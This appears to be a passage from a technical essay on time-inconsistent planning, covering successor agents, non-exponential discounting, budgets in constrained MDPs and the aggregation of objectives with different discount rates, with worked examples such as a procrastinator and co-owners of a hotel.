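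Suppose an agent is allowed an expected total cost of 5 and hands over to a successor after incurring 4. If the successor receives only the original instruction, it may incur another 5, for a total of 9. Giving it a record of the cost already incurred prevents this. For the truck on the open road, the successor would instead need the changed goal, which already counts the deliveries in snow.

For some goals, the successor only needs to know how much time has passed since the start. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes someone who can buy a gym membership for a reward of $-1$, then exercise for a reward of $-16$, then receive a reward of $30$ for the benefits. She divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1+t$. At the start, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so she buys the membership.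 If she counts time afresh from her arrival at the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she goes home.

Skalse and Abate prove that an agent committed to its original preferences may have to act differently in the same state depending on how long ago it began. In tasks that always end, naive and sophisticated agents can both use stationary policies. Losing memory may therefore make no difference to a naive agent, but it can turn a committed agent into a naive one. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) argues that when a learning algorithm's discount rate varies with delay, a policy that depends only on the state may be optimizing an objective that restarts at every step. To pursue one fixed objective, the agent needs the elapsed time in its state.

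Restarting the problem can also change a reference point, such as an investor's initial wealth. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo note that plans can then conflict even under ordinary exponential discounting.

Designers sometimes want older outcomes to count for less. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) considers a society that divides resources fairly over time but does not want an allocation from ten years ago to affect decisions today. It suggests discounting past outcomes or counting only those in a recent window. Either rule at least makes discarding the past part of the goal, whereas an accidental restart discards everything before a date set by chance.

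### Environments where every state comes back

The starting date does not matter if the goal concerns long-run averages and the process keeps returning to every state whatever the agent does. Each stationary policy's averages are then the same from any starting state, so the best policy for the steady state stays best later, as Osogami and Morimura observe.

The residual constraint gives the same answer. If the plan uses up a limit $w$ exactly, every branch averages $w$, so no branch has slack that another could use. Setting $g = w$ in the formula gives $f \le w$, the original limit.

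The argument also covers nonlinear goals. Suppose the truck now runs every day, snow blocks the road on half the days, and the agent maximises the smaller of the two villages' long-run average deliveries. Choosing (10, 0) on every open day brings each village an average of 5 crates a day. This is still the best stationary policy on an open morning, because B will get its crates on future snowy days. In the single-trip problem, B would never get those crates if the road was open.

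But nothing the agent does for a finite time changes a long-run average. On an open morning the agent could just as well deliver (4, 4) today and begin the plan tomorrow. If it reasons this way every open morning, the average deliveries are (2, 7). To avoid this, the agent has to either choose only among stationary policies or keep its old plan whenever that plan ties for best.

A similar problem arises in a task that is long but finite. Suppose the truck runs for 100 days and the first morning is open. Under the original plan, the expected totals are now (505, 495). Replacing one delivery of (10, 0) with (4, 4) changes them to (499, 499), so the plan is no longer optimal, but it falls short by only 4 crates in 499. The agent can make the replacement today or later. If it prefers today whenever the two tie, the cost of re-planning depends on whether it counts past deliveries:

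| What the agent does on open days | Expected total for A | Expected total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original plan | 500 | 500 |
| Re-plans, counting past deliveries | 455 | 530 |
| Re-plans, ignoring past deliveries | 200 | 700 |

An agent that ignores the past makes a replacement on every open day, so a discrepancy of less than 1 percent on one morning grows into a loss of 60 percent for A. An agent that counts past deliveries sees that A is 10 crates behind after a snowy day and chooses (10, 0) until A has caught up. Its record was useless when there was only one trip. Over 100 trips, about 50 days are snowy, and the actual past contains most of the information that a single open morning lacks.

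### Branches that never rejoin

More time does not help in Haviv's example, because the process never leaves the chain it enters. Osogami and Morimura report that the known counterexamples for constrained problems over an infinite horizon share this feature.

We can check this by letting the process leave each chain after 1,000 steps and return to x. An agent at y will then keep facing the risk of chain 1. A policy of always choosing b has a long-run bad share of 0.15 from y as well as from x, so the agent keeps to a.

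With discounting, however, a way back may come too late to matter. At a discount factor of 0.99, an event 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004. Choosing b at y then gives a discounted bad share of almost exactly 0.1, which meets the limit, so the agent switches to b as if the chains were permanent. Whether a branch is effectively irreversible therefore depends on how far ahead the agent looks. The exception is damage such as the rover destroying its wheels, which is irreversible at any horizon because there are no later trips over which to average it.

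### What happens to an unspent budget

Discounting also changes the size of a limit as time passes. Suppose an agent's expected discounted cost may be at most 5, with a discount factor of 0.99. A cost incurred at step 100 counts for only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$ of its size. If the agent incurs no cost before then, the budget rule from *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* therefore gives it

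$$\frac{5}{0.99^{100}} \approx 13.7$$

to spend from step 100 onwards. The unspent budget grows by about 1 percent per step, like savings in a bank. An agent that re-plans with a fresh limit of 5 gives up the other 8.7.

The unspent budget can grow indefinitely. If no step can cost more than 1, the discounted cost of all future steps is at most $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The unspent budget passes 100 after 299 steps without cost, and the agent can then incur the maximum cost at every later step without exceeding its limit. Ho and colleagues' planner uses the same comparison between budget and maximum future cost to confirm that its most cautious policy will stay within budget. The comparison is less reassuring for a designer who worries about late failures, because a long period of good behaviour removes the constraint altogether.

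Whether this growth is reasonable depends on what the discount factor represents. Lattimore and Hutter mention that it can represent a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the agent stops at each step. Out of 1,000 such agents, about 366 are still running after 100 steps. If none has incurred any cost so far, each survivor can incur 13.7, for a total of about 5,000, or 5 for each of the original 1,000. The survivors use the allowance of those that stopped, much as the lottery winner uses what the losers leave. If the designer chose the discount factor only to keep the sums finite, no other agents have stopped, and the growth is an accident of the mathematics. A cap on the average cost per step avoids this growth.

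### Objectives with different discount rates

Constrained and nonlinear goals can be time-inconsistent because they combine averages over several branches. When objectives have different discount factors, even a plain weighted sum can be inconsistent, including in deterministic problems.

Let objective $i$ have weight $w_i$, discount factor $\gamma_i$ and expected return $V_i(h)$ from situation $h$ onwards. At step $t$, the original goal ranks continuations by

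$$\sum_i w_i\,\gamma_i^t\,V_i(h).$$

An agent that re-plans at step $t$ drops the factors $\gamma_i^t$. This does not affect how it ranks policies if the factors are all equal. But suppose two objectives have equal initial weights and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9. Under the original plan, the first objective has 72 percent of the weight at step 10 and 99 percent at step 50. An agent that re-plans at either step resets that weight to 50 percent.

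Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with a procrastinator who can work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Course of action | Total value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
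| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the agent solves the same problem again each day, so it plays every day and ends up with the worst course in the table. Every later self would also prefer always working to always playing, by 3 to 1.

Foresight alone does not help here. If the task has an end date, the last self plays, because play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Today's choice does not affect what any later self can do, so each earlier self plays too. The agent needs either a way to bind itself or a clock to track the date. In the original plan, play on day two is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so an agent that knows the date works.

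Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study the same problem when the objectives belong to different people. Alice and Bob own a hotel that brings each of them 3 million dollars a year. They can expand it in any year. Expanding costs each of them 1 million that year and raises their incomes to 6 million each per year from the next year on. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. If either could decide alone, Alice would expand at once and Bob would never expand.

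| Policy | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand at once | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Wait one year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| Wait two years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| Wait three years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never expand | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The best plan for the sum is to wait two years. A manager who re-plans every year and restarts the count always has two more years to wait, so the hotel never expands.

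A randomised stationary policy also falls short of the full value. Expanding with probability 1/4 each year gives 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues print 1/4 as the probability of waiting, which would give 13.25.) The usual guarantee that some stationary policy matches the best plan requires a common discount factor, so it fails here.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that an optimal plan needs only a counter of the steps since the start. After finitely many steps, the plan is to do whatever is best for the most patient person, with the other people's interests used only to break ties. This switch can come late if the discount factors are close, and in one of their examples, with factors of 10/19 and 11/21, it takes about 760 steps.

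It is debatable whether the less patient person should lose all influence. The plan reflects how little Bob cares at the start about the distant future, but when that future becomes the present, he cares about it as much as Alice does. Restarting at equal weights gives the later Bob a say, but as the procrastinator example shows, it can leave every self worse off.

### Why no fixed set of weights works

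Pitis proves that the conflict cannot be avoided by choosing better weights. The theorem concerns several objectives and a combined preference, none of which depends on the past, and has four axioms:

1. *Expected utility:* each objective and the combined preference satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, including independence.
2. *Dynamic consistency:* the ranking of two continuations is the same just before and just after the action that leads to them.
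3. *Pareto indifference:* if every objective is indifferent between two options, the combined preference is too.
4. *Technical conditions:* the combined preference exists for every possible set of objectives, and each objective can affect it.

If there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two, no combined preference satisfies all four.

The proof uses a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to show that, by axioms 1 and 3, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights everywhere. If two continuations are equally good for objective 1 but differ by $D$ for objective 2, their combined values differ by $w_2 D$ after the action that leads to them. Before that action, they differ by $w_2\gamma_2 D$, since objective 2 discounts the future by $\gamma_2$. But axioms 1 and 2 also give the combined preference its own discount factor,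 $\gamma_\Sigma$, so the difference before the action must be $\gamma_\Sigma w_2 D$. Therefore $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_2$. The same argument with the objectives exchanged gives $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_1$, which is impossible if the two discount factors differ.

Independence is not the problem here, unlike with constraints on averages. Pitis keeps all four axioms and gives up the assumption that the combined preference ignores the past. The weights can then change after each step:

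$$w_i \;\to\; w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}.$$

For each objective, the agent adds the product of these ratios so far to its state. It can then re-plan at any time and arrive at the same plan. If the discount factors are constant, these products depend only on the elapsed time, so the agent only needs to track time. Pitis also allows discount factors that vary with the state and action, in which case the agent has to store the products themselves.

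Another way to avoid the inconsistency would be to impose one discount factor on every objective. Pitis raises the possibility of an objectively right time preference but doesn't settle whether there is one. The choice of $\gamma_\Sigma$, which also remains open, affects how preferences at different dates combine but not the ranking of continuations from a given history.

### How long the first preferences should bind

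With the stored weights, the first self decides everything that follows. Pitis regards this as a strong reason not to insist on dynamic consistency over long periods, since people's preferences change and a generation should not have to carry out its ancestors' wishes. Giving every date an equal say also has a drawback, because the best stationary policy for the procrastinator is to work every day, which denies the first self a day of play that would hurt nobody.

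Pitis proposes two compromises. Under *N-step commitment*, the agent resets the stored numbers to 1 every $N$ steps, which amounts to a scheduled restart. The first self loses little if $N$ is large. Whatever happens afterwards, playing once and then working for 30 days is already worth 3.09 to the procrastinator's first self, which is more than always working. But the procrastinator plays again after every reset.

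*Historical discounting* replaces the sudden reset with a gradual one. Let $y_i$ be the current weight of objective $i$ and $w_i$ the weight that the present self would choose afresh. The new weight is

$$\eta\, y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma} + (1-\eta)\,w_i,$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\eta = 1$ the agent keeps its first plan, and at $\eta = 0$ it re-plans from scratch at every step. If we set $\gamma_\Sigma = 0.9$ for the procrastinator, it plays once and then always works when $\eta$ is above 0.9. When $\eta$ is 0.6 or less, it never stops playing. A little respect for earlier preferences is therefore not enough in this example.

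Pitis also tests the method on a procrastinator whose tastes change over the first ten steps, from pleasure in playing at any time to a lasting wish to play once every ten steps.

| η | Behaviour | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
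| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

At $\eta = 0.98$ the first self gives up only 0.002, and the new tastes prevail after about 50 steps. The loss is this small because the first self discounts the distant future heavily. A more patient first self would lose more by giving up control at the same point.
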